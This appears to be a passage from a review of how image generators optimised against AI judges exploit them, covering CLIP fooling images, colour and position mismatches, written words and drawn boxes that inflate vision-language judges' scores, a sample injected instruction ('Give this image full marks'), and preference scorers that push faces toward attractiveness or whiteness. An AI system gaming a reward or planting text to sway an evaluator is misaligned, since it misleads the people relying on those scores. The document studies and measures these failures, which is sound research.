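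Freiberger and colleagues attribute these scores to the modality gap. CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its vector space, so even a well-matched pair only reaches a cosine of about 0.3. An image vector that leaves the region of natural images and moves towards the texts gets closer to many texts at once, which noise-like images can do, unlike photographs. In tests that supported this explanation, moving the image and text vectors towards each other, each by a quarter of the distance between their averages, made the existing fooling images almost useless. One that had outscored 99.9% of the real images in 25 ImageNet classes now outscored only 3.2%. But a new image optimised against the adjusted model still outscored 63.2%, so the adjustment protects much less well against a loop that keeps optimising against the adjusted judge.

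The same images also scored highly on prompts that nobody had targeted. For the other 975 ImageNet classes, the three fooling images from the main experiment outscored between 74% and 89% of the real pictures on average. This matters for loops that train a generator's weights on many prompts, because the generator would be rewarded for any pattern that raises the score on all of them. Scoring each image against unrelated prompts should expose such a pattern, since a picture of apples should not score 0.54 for "Guernica".

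The search gave poor results when Freiberger and colleagues limited the change in each colour value to 10 or less. Liu and colleagues had a much easier goal, since they needed only to raise one photograph's score for one text rather than beat real images on 25 classes. Freiberger and colleagues also found that cropping or covering part of a fooling image weakens it, because the pattern spreads over the whole picture. This fits the reasoning behind AugCLIP. The newer models BLIP and SigLIP also gave such images higher scores than real ones.

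### Training through the judge's gradient

A generator can learn from a judge's score alone or from the gradient passed back through the judge into the generator's weights. The gradient shows how each pixel should change. In *FAIL*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on the generator FLUX.1-dev. One of their judges was HPSv3, a frozen model of human preferences. They measured prompt following separately with UniGen-Bench.

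| Training | HPSv3 score | UniGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example images only | 9.28 | 58.22 |
| HPSv3, through its gradient | 12.21 | 58.50 |
| HPSv3, score only | 12.56 | 61.27 |

Training through the gradient raised the HPSv3 score by almost 3 points over plain fine-tuning but barely changed prompt following. The images had oversaturated colours and unnatural fine texture. Training on the score alone reached a slightly higher HPSv3 score and improved prompt following by 3 points.

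Ma and colleagues mainly studied discriminators, judges that learn during training to tell the generator's images from good examples. They say a discriminator could be built on CLIP, but the purely visual model they tested was DINOv3, so their results bear on CLIP only indirectly. With DINOv3, the generator scored 60.65 on UniGen-Bench when trained through the discriminator's gradient and 64.23 when trained with its score alone. They suggest that a smaller model's gradients are easier to hack, but the weak result could also be due to DINOv3 never receiving the prompt.

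In a longer run with a discriminator, however, training through the gradient kept improving for 2,000 steps, while training on the score alone collapsed after about 450. A discriminator keeps learning and can start to penalise a trick the generator has found. CLIP normally stays frozen in a generation loop, so the HPSv3 comparison is more relevant to CLIP.

### A red cube on a blue sphere

Coarse matching needs no unusual pixels. Take the prompt "a red cube on a blue sphere" and suppose that CLIP's text encoder simply added up the vectors of the words:

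c = red + cube + on + blue + sphere

"A blue cube on a red sphere" has exactly the same sum, and so does "a blue sphere on a red cube". If the image encoder also recorded only which colours and shapes are present, all three pictures would get the same score for the prompt. A loop would then choose between them by something else, such as a cleaner background. If half of a generator's images had the colours the wrong way round, best-of-n would pick a wrong one about half the time, however large n was.

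The real CLIP does only slightly better than this. *Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) generated images of coloured objects and automatically filtered out the faulty ones. It then tested whether 20 CLIP and SigLIP models could choose the right caption from a set with the colours or positions swapped. People and three vision-language models that answer questions took the same tests. The ranges cover objects on a white background and in realistic scenes.

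| Percentage correct | Chance | CLIP | SigLIP | Vision-language models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of two objects | 50 | 54.9–75.0 | 69.3–76.4 | 88.3–90.3 | 94.5–97.5 |
| Colours of three objects | 16.7 | 13.9–20.1 | 14.9–20.1 | 82.5–89.8 | 94.5–97.0 |
| Positions of two objects | 50 | 53.9–70.9 | 56.5–76.9 | 79.0–89.2 | 96.0–97.5 |

With three objects, the CLIP and SigLIP models did about as well as guessing. They can recognise colours, since the best of them picked the correct colour of a single object from a list of 20 about 90% of the time, but they don't link each colour to its object. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) gives an example of the same fault. Given the text "a green square" and a picture of a red square and a green circle, CLIP divided its attention between the two shapes, each of which matches half the description.

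Sbrolli and colleagues varied the caption and kept the image fixed, whereas a generation loop varies the image for a fixed caption. Winoground, an older benchmark, tests both directions using two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. According to *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders (2025)*, models like CLIP score only slightly above chance on it.

The cause is probably the same as for counting, since a training batch rarely contains both a caption and its swapped version. *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that CLIP's training objective does not force the encoders to tell such captions apart. But the failure is not inherent to the architecture. In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026), OpenCLIP reached 41.3% on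 objects and their relations when it judged the parts separately and 28.8% when it judged them jointly, while CE-CLIP, a variant of CLIP, reached 38.5% separately and 49.9% jointly.

CLIP scores also correlate weakly with human ratings of generated images. In a comparison of twelve metrics by Kasaei and colleagues, CLIP's correlation with human ratings was 0.282 for colours, compared with 0.772 for the best metric, and 0.369 for 2D positions, compared with 0.533 for the best metric. When they predicted the human ratings from all twelve metrics together, CLIP received a weight of zero for counts and for 2D positions, meaning it added nothing to the prediction beyond the other eleven metrics.

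### Moving the object instead of correcting it

CLIP also responds to differences that do not matter to the request. In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) took photographs with one main object and captions such as "There is a dog", and changed the layout without changing the content. Flipping the image vertically raised CLIPScore and four other metrics by about 6 to 8%. Scores were 7 to 9% higher with the object at the bottom right than at the top left, and they peaked when it filled 50 to 70% of the picture. Annotators compared 480 pairs, including some with changed captions, and a majority had no preference for 96.6% of the pairs.

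A 7% change in a CLIP score of 0.30 is about 0.02. Agarwal and colleagues scored captions of existing photographs, so nobody knows yet how far a generation loop would exploit these preferences. AugCLIP should weaken the preference for a position to the extent that its random shifts move the object. It cannot do this for swapped colours, because none of its changes swaps the colours of two objects.

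### Which loops reach which weakness

Loops that follow CLIP's gradient produce adversarial detail most easily, whether they adjust pixels, latent codes, starting noise or the generator's weights. A generator offers some protection because it can only add patterns it is able to produce, but BigGAN was able to produce one in the example of the dog that never became a cat.

Freiberger and colleagues also built a fooling image without the gradient, using only CLIP's scores, but this search takes much longer. It ran for 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates, more than half a million scored images, and the result reached only 0.32 to 0.38 on the painting titles. Best-of-n with a few dozen ordinary samples is very unlikely to find such a pattern. Reinforcement learning on scores falls between these two, since it scores many thousands of images and carries whatever worked into the next round.

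Any loop can exploit coarse matching, because image generators already produce pictures that don't match their prompts. Sbrolli and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large for 100,000 realistic scenes with two coloured objects. By their automatic checks, 79.5% of the images had the right objects, but only 36.2% had both the right objects and the right colours. More than half of the images with the right objects therefore had a colour mistake that CLIP may overlook.

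Prompt rewriting mostly exploits this second weakness. A rewriter controls only the prompt, and the generator turns any prompt into a more or less natural picture. A rewritten prompt can still specify a close-up with the apples large and low in the frame, which may raise the CLIP score even though the fourth apple is still missing.

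## How writing and drawn marks mislead vision-language judges

Vision-language judges catch many mistakes that CLIP misses, such as colours on the wrong objects. They are also much better than CLIP at reading text in images, and a generation loop can exploit that. A judge checking whether a picture shows four apples can get its answer by counting the apples or by reading the word "four" written in the picture.

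### Written claims and written instructions

Most of these judges cut an image into patches, turn the patches into vectors and place them in one sequence with the words of the question. A language model then computes its answer from the whole sequence. This design does not separate what the picture depicts from what is written in it, so the model has to learn from its training data how much to rely on writing. Relying on it is usually right in ordinary photographs, where, for example, the label on a closed jar is the best evidence of its contents. It is wrong in the lettered image, where the word "four" appears on a table with three apples in plain view.

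Models can follow the writing even when the picture contradicts it. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) compared videos without added text to videos with text that contradicted the events shown. In one type of error, a model reported that an event happened twice because the text gave that number, although the video showed a different one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that compare written answers about an image. These judges often preferred the more informative answer even when they could recognise that it conflicted with the image. A judge that can count the apples in a picture may therefore still give the picture a high score when the number of apples is wrong.

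*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) measured how much judges depend on the image. Twenty-six models graded written answers about images on a scale of 1 to 10, then graded them again with each image replaced by a black one. A good judge should lower its grade the second time, because the black image doesn't support the answer. Gemini 3 Pro lowered its grades by 91% of the possible amount on average and Claude Opus 4.5 by 68%, but GPT-5.1 by only 19%. The test covers answers about images rather than generated pictures, but it shows that a recent judge can give a good grade with almost no visual evidence.

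Text in an image can mislead a judge by making a false claim or by giving an instruction. Putting an instruction such as "Give this image full marks" in a picture is usually called prompt injection. The word "four" on the tabletop is a claim. A judge that reliably ignored every instruction in an image could still accept "four" as evidence of four apples, so protection against prompt injection does not remove the typographic shortcut. A generation loop can also find the claim more easily than an instruction, because the prompt already contains the word "four".

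### Eight turtles and the word "sixx"

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, reported an early case in which training produced such writing. They adjusted the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 using DDPO, a method that makes high-scoring images more likely. To score how well an image matched its prompt, they had LLaVA, an open vision-language model, write a short description of the image, then used BERTScore to compare the description with the prompt.

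BERTScore represents each word, or part of a word, as a vector that depends on its context. The version used here, called recall, looks for the best match in the description for each word of the prompt and averages the results:

R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(pᵢ, dⱼ)

Here p₁ to pₘ are the vectors of the prompt's words and the dⱼ are those of the description's words. The image affects the reward only through LLaVA's description. If the description includes "six turtles", the reward is the same whether LLaVA counted the animals or read a word in the image.

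Black and colleagues trained the generator on prompts of the form "n animals". It learned to add text that loosely resembled the requested number. One image showed eight turtles with the words "sixx ttutttas" above them.

The misspelling shows how little the generator had to learn. Stable Diffusion 1.4 spells badly, but its writing only had to be close enough to influence LLaVA's description. The form of the reward may also have encouraged the shortcut. With a prompt as short as "six turtles", once the generator can draw turtles, the number is nearly all that is left to improve. Learning to draw letters that gradually resemble "six" could be easier than learning to control the exact number of animals.

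The same type of reward worked much better for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The untrained generator never got that prompt right, but training on many animals and activities together made the pictures clearly more faithful. Rewards from a vision-language model can therefore be useful despite the counting failure, which Black and colleagues present as an example without saying how often it occurred. They knew of no general way to prevent such failures. For the pictures they showed, they hand-picked the last saved version of each model before it began to deteriorate.

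### A clock with the time written on its face

In *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025) found the same shortcut with a newer generator, without changing its weights. Their method searches for a good image during generation. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture in many steps, and the early stages are too noisy for a judge to score. A flow map is a network that predicts the finished picture from an early stage. The judge scores this prediction, and the search uses the gradient of the score to steer the next step and keeps the best of several candidates.

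The reward comes from a yes/no question about the picture:

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no)))

The numbers z_yes and z_no are the judge's raw scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The reward is 0.5 when they are equal and approaches 1 as "Yes" becomes much more likely than "No".

For the prompt "An analog clock showing exactly 4:45", the question was "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?" The search produced an image that earned a high reward, although the clock's hands showed the wrong time and "4:45" was written on its face. The wording of the question allowed this, because in a sense the clock did show 4:45.

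A generator's bad spelling gives little protection against such a search. On prompts that ask for text, Sabour and colleagues' fast version of the generator FLUX.1-dev passed 3.7% of tests without the search and up to 50.9% with it, according to a separate model that graded the images. Since the search can produce requested writing so much more often, it can presumably produce unrequested writing too.

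Sabour and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a longer, stricter question that rules out the known tricks. It might add that the clock's hands must show the time and that digits do not count. They report that this worked when there were only a few cases to exclude, but became unreliable with four or more conditions. The search then got stuck on images it could not improve.

The second remedy replaced the question with several simpler ones and added up the rewards. For the clock, the separate questions were whether the hour hand lay between 4 and 5, whether the minute hand was at 9, and whether the second hand was at 12.

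Sabour and colleagues found that summing the scores from several questions was more robust in practice than asking a single question, although the judge has to run once for each question. The sum also helps the search by giving partial credit. A clock with only its minute hand misplaced might score almost nothing on the single question but about two thirds of the maximum when the scores from three questions are added.

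They did not publish success rates for either remedy. Asking separate questions may not fully remove the shortcut, since a judge that reads "4:45" could infer that the minute hand must be at 9. This remedy also requires questions about visible parts that together settle the original question. Such questions are easy to find for a clock but harder for four apples, because "Are there four?" can't be broken into simpler questions unless the prompt also specifies where each apple goes.

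### The FRAME experiment

The turtles and the clock show that optimisation can find the shortcut, but two examples are too few to measure how much writing changes a judge's score. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added the writing themselves to measure this effect. Their benchmark, FRAME, has 500 images generated by DALL-E 3, 100 in each of five domains: people, animals, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and illustrations.

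They deliberately made many of the images wrong. They combined details such as an object, a number, a background and an action into a request, for example three flamingos drinking in a meadow. They then changed some of the details before generating the image, so DALL-E 3 might draw four flamingos in a rainforest. People rated how well each image matched the original request on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rating was 2.57. Flawed images suit the test because the shortcut matters most when the requested content is missing.

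Eight judges scored each image from 0 to 5 before and after each manipulation. Hwang and colleagues got the most consistent effect by printing the whole request on the image in small type. The request described what the generator should draw and included no instructions about scoring, so this manipulation tests the effect of a written claim more than that of an injected instruction.

| Judge | Smallest rise in a domain, in points | Largest rise | Average of five domains |
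|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.26 | 1.19 | 0.82 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 0.16 | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.22 | 1.39 | 0.82 |

The average score rose for every judge in every domain, but by very different amounts. LLaVA-1.5-13B's average for animals more than doubled, from 0.83 to 1.74. GPT-4o's average for indoor scenes rose 44%, from 1.14 to 1.64, while GPT-4.1's averages rose by only 4.0 to 7.0%. Percentages can mislead because many of the original averages were low. They can also hide large effects near the top of the scale. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's average for the unaltered indoor scenes was already 4.51, so it could rise by less than half a point.

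Printing a single keyword from the request, such as "Cat", on the image usually had a smaller effect than printing the whole request. The words "Reference Image", which don't describe the content, lowered GPT-4o's average in all five domains. The rise in GPT-4o's scores with the printed request was therefore probably caused by the match between the words and the request, not by a simple preference for pictures with writing. By contrast, "Reference Image" raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's averages by 7 to 37%, which suggests that part of its large response to the printed request came from the presence of any writing, or from the suggestion that the image was a correct example.

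### Boxes, brightness and borders

Drawn marks can have a larger effect than words. Hwang and colleagues drew boxes by hand around the main objects in all domains except outdoor scenes. GPT-4o's average score rose from 1.14 to 2.05 for indoor scenes and from 0.67 to 1.19 for animals. GPT-4.1's averages rose by 13 to 18% in three domains and fell slightly for illustrations. But boxes lowered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's average in all four domains and Qwen2.5-VL-32B's in three, so vision-language judges do not generally favor boxes.

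A judge may treat a box as a sign that the object inside it is correct, but the box may also make the object easier to see. Boxes around three pianos in a cluttered theatre, for example, make them easier to find and count, so a higher score could be more accurate. FRAME's human ratings give some reason to take this second explanation seriously. Indoor scenes averaged 2.48 on a 1-to-5 scale, equivalent to about 1.85 on a 0-to-5 scale, and GPT-4o's score with boxes was closer to this than its original score. The comparison is crude, because people and judges may use their scales differently, and Hwang and colleagues did not report how well the judges' scores agreed with the human ratings before or after any manipulation.

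The other manipulations changed the appearance of the whole picture. Adjusting the brightness raised GPT-4.1's average scores by at most 6.4%, and adding black borders raised GPT-4.1-mini's by 2.3 to 17.1%. With GPT-4.1-mini, darkening the images helped most for people and outdoor scenes, while making them much brighter helped most for indoor scenes.

A beauty filter on the images of people had no consistent effect either. Four judges gave slightly higher average scores and four gave lower ones, with changes between −8.3% and +3.8%. Hwang and colleagues say most of the open models markedly preferred filtered faces, but the three open models that gave higher averages raised them by only 2.6 to 3.8%.

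### What counts as a successful manipulation

Hwang and colleagues conclude that all the judges are vulnerable in all domains. They support this partly with a success rate, which counts a manipulation as successful if the average score in a domain rises by even 0.01 points. With 100 images per domain, small rises are also uncertain, and the published tables give no error margins. If the changes in individual images' scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, the average change would have a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.05, so GPT-4.1's rise of 0.07 for animals could easily be chance.

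The choice of settings makes the success rate even harder to interpret. For each judge and domain, Hwang and colleagues tried 16 settings for brightness, 16 for mid-tone contrast, seven border widths and five text positions, and reported the most effective setting for each type of change. If brightness changed the averages only at random, the original and its 16 altered versions would be equally likely to have the highest average, so the best altered version would beat the original in 16 cases out of 17. For text, it would do so in five cases out of six. Over all the tests, random changes alone would produce a success rate of about 82%. The reported rates for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are lower, at 67.65% and 64.71%, so they are not evidence that the judges are vulnerable.

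Printing the request raised all 40 averages, while random changes would raise about 33. If the results were independent, all 40 would rise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The rises for the LLaVA models are also far too large to be chance. FRAME therefore gives good evidence that printing the request raises scores, but much weaker evidence about brightness, borders and filters.

The experiment has two further limits. First, the judges were instructed to consider quality and coherence as well as relevance to the request, so a change in brightness might legitimately change the score. Second, Hwang and colleagues did not check that the manipulations left the relevant content intact. Text in the centre of a picture can cover an object, and a strong change in brightness can alter a colour specified in the request.

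A person also chose and added every manipulation in FRAME, so the results are an imperfect guide to generation loops. A generator has to write the words itself and may produce only garbled text like "sixx ttutttas". But a long search can try far more than five positions, and a generator can place the word on a sign or a tabletop, where it looks like part of the scene.

### Pairwise choices and warnings

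Writing on an image can also mislead a judge that compares two images. Hwang and colleagues generated a second image for each request and had GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of the two, showing it each pair in both orders. Without writing, the original images won no more often than the new ones in four of the five domains. After the researchers printed the request on the original images, those images won more often than the new ones in all four.

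The printed request had raised GPT-4.1-mini's scores by only 0.08 points on average, but it still changed which set won. The two sets came from the same generator with the same settings, so their quality was probably similar, and the judge's instructions discouraged ties. Best-of-n sampling is similar, because all n candidates come from the same generator and small differences often determine which one is chosen.

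Hwang and colleagues also tried to correct the judge with instructions. In one version they told GPT-4.1-mini to ignore superficial changes that do not affect how well the image matches the request, and in another they told it to reason step by step before scoring. The table shows the average rise over the four domains in which they could test every manipulation.

| Manipulation | Ordinary instructions | With a warning | Step-by-step reasoning |
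|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request printed | 5.8% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Keyword printed | 6.6% | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| Black border | 10.4% | 10.1% | 7.4% |
| Boxes around objects | −1.0% | 1.4% | 4.1% |

The warning made almost no difference. Reasoning reduced the effect of borders but increased the effect of boxes, perhaps because the boxes drew the model's attention to objects it then mentioned in its reasoning. The test provides little evidence about warnings in general, because GPT-4.1-mini already responded only weakly to the printed request and the warning did not mention writing. A more specific instruction, such as "Count the objects and ignore any words", might work better, particularly for a judge with a larger bias.

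*It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) gives another reason to doubt instructions to ignore part of the input. In its tests, 13 judges labelled 200 sentences as figurative or literal and were told to decide from the sentence alone. Adding an image still changed about 20% of the labels. These changes mostly did not follow the image's content, since only 37% of the labels that differed between a matching and a misleading image moved towards the meaning shown. Material that a judge is told to ignore can therefore make its answers less stable without pushing them in a predictable direction.

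### Tests of newer judges

All the judges in FRAME date from 2025 or earlier. Later tests include much stronger models, but most of them measure how far the scores move and not whether they rise. In the study by Lee and colleagues, one manipulation printed the question, or keywords from it, on the image. Their stability measure compares the change in the grade with the largest change possible:

stability = average of 1 − |y − y′| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

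Here y is the original grade and y′ is the grade after the manipulation. GPT-5.1 had a stability of 0.908, Claude Opus 4.5 0.903 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.933, while the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 0.767. For an answer with an original grade of 8, a stability of 0.908 corresponds to a change of about 0.6 points. All four models were less stable under visual alterations that kept the meaning of the picture, so printed words were not unusually disruptive for them.

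In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) dealt with two of FRAME's main weaknesses. They studied judges that grade edited photographs, and used other models and human annotators to check that each added mark left the requested edit intact. They also measured how much each judge's grades vary anyway, both on images with nothing added and when the judge graded the same image repeatedly. The table shows the average change, up or down, in the 1-to-10 grade for following the instruction.

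| Change to the image | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 | VIEScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Box | 0.94 | 1.49 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| Sticker | 1.08 | 1.48 | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| Brightness | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Control with nothing added | 0.62 | 1.75 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Same image graded again | 0.92 | 1.37 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

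The last two rows show that the five judges differ in their sensitivity to text, though they would seem about equally sensitive without those rows. Grading the same image again changed GPT-5.5's grades almost as much as text did, and changed Gemini 3.5's more. For Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, text had at least two and a half times the effect of either control. A small sticker affected these two judges even more, so the content of the writing may not be the main cause, and any unexpected object on the picture can change the grade.

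These figures combine rises and falls, so they are not evidence that text earns better grades. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) found that overlaid text can raise scores, though by limited amounts. Text outside the image can also raise them. Huang and colleagues found that all five judges gave higher grades on average when their instructions falsely stated that most other evaluators favoured the edit.

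### When a small bias is enough

Printed words change the strongest judges' scores only slightly relative to the whole scale, but a small change can still affect training because the loop compares candidates with each other. Suppose a generator cannot yet draw four apples and makes four pictures with three apples each. A judge gives three of them 1.65. The fourth has the word "four" on the table and gets 1.77, the same 0.12 rise that GPT-4.1 showed for images of people. GRPO then gives the fourth picture a normalised score of 1.73, the same as if the writing had added 1.2 points, and training makes such images more likely.

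The result changes if one of the four pictures is correct. With scores of 1.65, 1.65, 1.77 and 3.00, the correct picture gets 1.73 and the lettered one gets −0.43, so training now discourages the writing. A small bias therefore does the most harm on prompts that the generator almost never satisfies. The turtles and the clock fit this pattern, since image generators often fail at exact counts and times. The same effect may also help explain the unrequested garbled text that Ban and colleagues observed, although they did not establish whether the judges were reading it.

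## How a judge's preferences change the style of the images

A judge that favours strong colour, gloss or pretty faces gives extra points for them on almost any prompt, whereas a word written in the image raises the score only when it fits the prompt. Changing a picture's look is also usually easier for a generator than changing its content. A generation loop can therefore turn a slight style bias into a uniform look that nobody requested.

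### How a slight preference adds up

Suppose a generator trains on 100 prompts. One change to its weights would correct the count in "four red apples on a table" and raise the judge's score for that prompt by 0.10. Another would make every picture slightly glossier and raise all 100 scores by 0.01. The correct count raises the average score by 0.001 and the gloss raises it by 0.01, so the training signal for gloss is ten times stronger. The difference is smaller in practice, because learning to count apples may also help the generator count other objects, but a change that corrects one prompt often doesn't improve others.

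Best-of-n sampling also shifts the style, without any training. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's score and some trait of the images. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, the chosen image exceeds the average image in that trait by

shift = ρ × mₙ

standard deviations. Here mₙ is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for n = 4 and 2.51 for n = 100. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, found a correlation of 0.35 between the attractiveness of real faces and their HPSv3 scores. With that correlation, choosing the best of 4 faces shifts attractiveness by 0.36 standard deviations, and choosing the best of 100 shifts it by 0.88.

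A loop that trains on its own selections repeats the shift in every round. Ten rounds of best-of-4 selection would move the average face by 3.6 standard deviations if the candidates stayed equally varied. In practice the images become more alike, which slows the shift.

Training a reward model on votes can also lead a loop to produce only the style that the majority prefers. Suppose 60% of voters prefer the glossier of two otherwise equal pictures. Under the Bradley-Terry model, gloss adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to the hidden quality r. A loop that maximises r will make every picture glossy, even though 40% of the votes went to the matte ones.

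### What the main scorers learned from

The common scorers build on CLIP or on BLIP, a similar model, and differ mainly in the human judgments they were trained on. The table combines descriptions from *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and from Hong and colleagues.

| Scorer | Built on | What the raters did |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP | Scored photographs and generated images from 1 to 10 |
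| PickScore | CLIP | Typed prompts into a web app and picked the image they preferred |
| HPS v2 | CLIP | Ranked groups of images by quality and match to the prompt, with quality taking precedence |
| ImageReward | BLIP | Scored match, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images overall |

The LAION predictor receives only the image, so it cannot check whether the image matches the request. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced the predictor's training data. About 60% of the images came from an English-language photography contest site. Another 34% were generated images rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, and at least half of these had only one rating. The remaining 6% were web images rated by 18 volunteers. Contest voters judged each photograph against a theme, and photographs on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor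 was trained on these votes as absolute scores, so it may rate a picture lower for being frightening.

Taylor and colleagues used the predictor to score 81,444 artworks from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes made up 39% of the collection but 73% of the works that scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. The predictor gave scores that high to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, but to only 1 of 762 by Picasso and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings. The image company Krea, as quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), also found a strong bias towards women, blurry backgrounds and overly soft textures. The predictor influenced the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion before any reward training, because they learned from images selected using its scores.

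HPS v2 was trained on 798,090 judgments of 433,760 image pairs, according to *CHATS* (2025). Hong and colleagues associate HPS with vivid backgrounds and striking colours. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of filling in missing parts of images, reports that PickScore favours dim light, muted colours and simple compositions with few details. But in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues used PickScore to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, and this added details and distorted the colours and style. In the same experiment, HPS v2 mostly changed the tone of the images, and ImageReward changed almost nothing.

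The look of the final images depends on both the scorer's bias and the generator's. *Follow-Your-Preference* found that PickScore suited a generator that made vibrant images, while HPS v2 suited one that made plain images, so in both cases the scorer's bias offset the generator's.

There is less evidence about general vision-language judges. The brightness and beauty-filter tests in FRAME showed mostly small or inconsistent effects. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that VQAScore, a judge that answers questions, ranked pictures of White people higher than pictures of Black people for positive descriptions and lower for negative ones. Judges of this kind did not learn from votes on pairs of generated images, but they can still pick up associations from their training data.

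### Attractive faces

The clearest evidence that style bias can start with human raters comes from a study of faces. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the images were AI-generated, although two in each set were real photographs. The participants then rated how attractive each face was. They tended to rank the more attractive of the two real photographs higher, even when they were told to judge only fidelity and quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

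Mannering and colleagues then looked for the same bias in the scorers. They used a generative model to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes, such as smiling, pale skin or attractiveness, one at a time in 100 portraits. For four of the five preference models, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other attribute. The correlation was 0.68 for HPS v2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For ImageReward it was 0.30, and it disappeared when each image had its own detailed caption.

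CLIP and the LAION predictor did not show this pattern, which suggests that it comes from training on human preferences. ImageReward's raters had instructions to judge prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness rather than personal taste, which may explain the model's weaker bias. But ImageReward also builds on BLIP instead of CLIP, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

The bias can override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO to adjust the starting noise for 20 steps with HPS v2.1 as the judge. Average attractiveness, which a separate model estimated on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87, while the HPS score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. HPS v2.1 receives the prompt and should have rewarded the original images for following it. This is a clear case of gaming because the score rose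 as the images moved away from the request.

Abdel Magid and colleagues, who also used ReNO, found that optimising with PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by an average of 19% for female subjects and 7% for male ones. With prompts that did not mention race, such as "a photo of a doctor", optimising with HPS turned 89.2% of the non-White subjects into people whom their method classified as White. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP.

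There are two reasons to treat the race figures with caution. Abdel Magid and colleagues had to search for unusual starting noise to get an initial image of, for example, an Asian doctor, so almost any change to the noise might bring back the generator's usual output. They also used CLIP to classify the faces, although CLIP is related to HPS and was itself one of the rewards tested. But more of the subjects kept their original race when they minimised the score instead of maximising it, so a return to the generator's default cannot be the whole explanation.

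Image generators have narrow beauty norms even without a judge in the loop. Of the 5,984 images that *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) generated from prompts about beauty and ugliness, 86.5% showed people with lighter skin and 74% showed people in a younger age group. A preference reward can push in the same direction. When Mannering and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPS v2.1 and a portrait generator with PickScore, the faces became more attractive, noticeably younger and more often female.

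They also tried to correct the scores afterwards. With S as the original score and A as the predicted attractiveness, the corrected score is

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁.

They chose β₀ and β₁ to minimise

L = ‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ · I(A; Ŝ).

Here I(A; Ŝ) is the mutual information, which measures how much a face's attractiveness tells us about its corrected score, and λ sets how strongly the correction removes that link. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The test covered only the scoring of finished images. In a loop, a generator could also learn to exploit errors in the attractiveness predictor.

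### Prompts that ask for ugliness

Preferences for colour, light and mood cause similar problems outside portraits. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add requests for faults that raters usually dislike, such as blur, clashing colours or deep shadow. In one example, the prompt described a noisy, low-quality image with poor lighting. HPSv3 gave 0.17 to an image that matched this description and 11.56 to a conventional image that didn't. It gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while polished AI images typically get 10 to 15.

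Guo and colleagues attribute part of this to how HPSv3's training data excluded disagreement. Annotators qualified only if they agreed with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and training used only image pairs on which the annotators agreed with more than 95% confidence. This filtering removes careless votes, but also pairs on which people's tastes differ.

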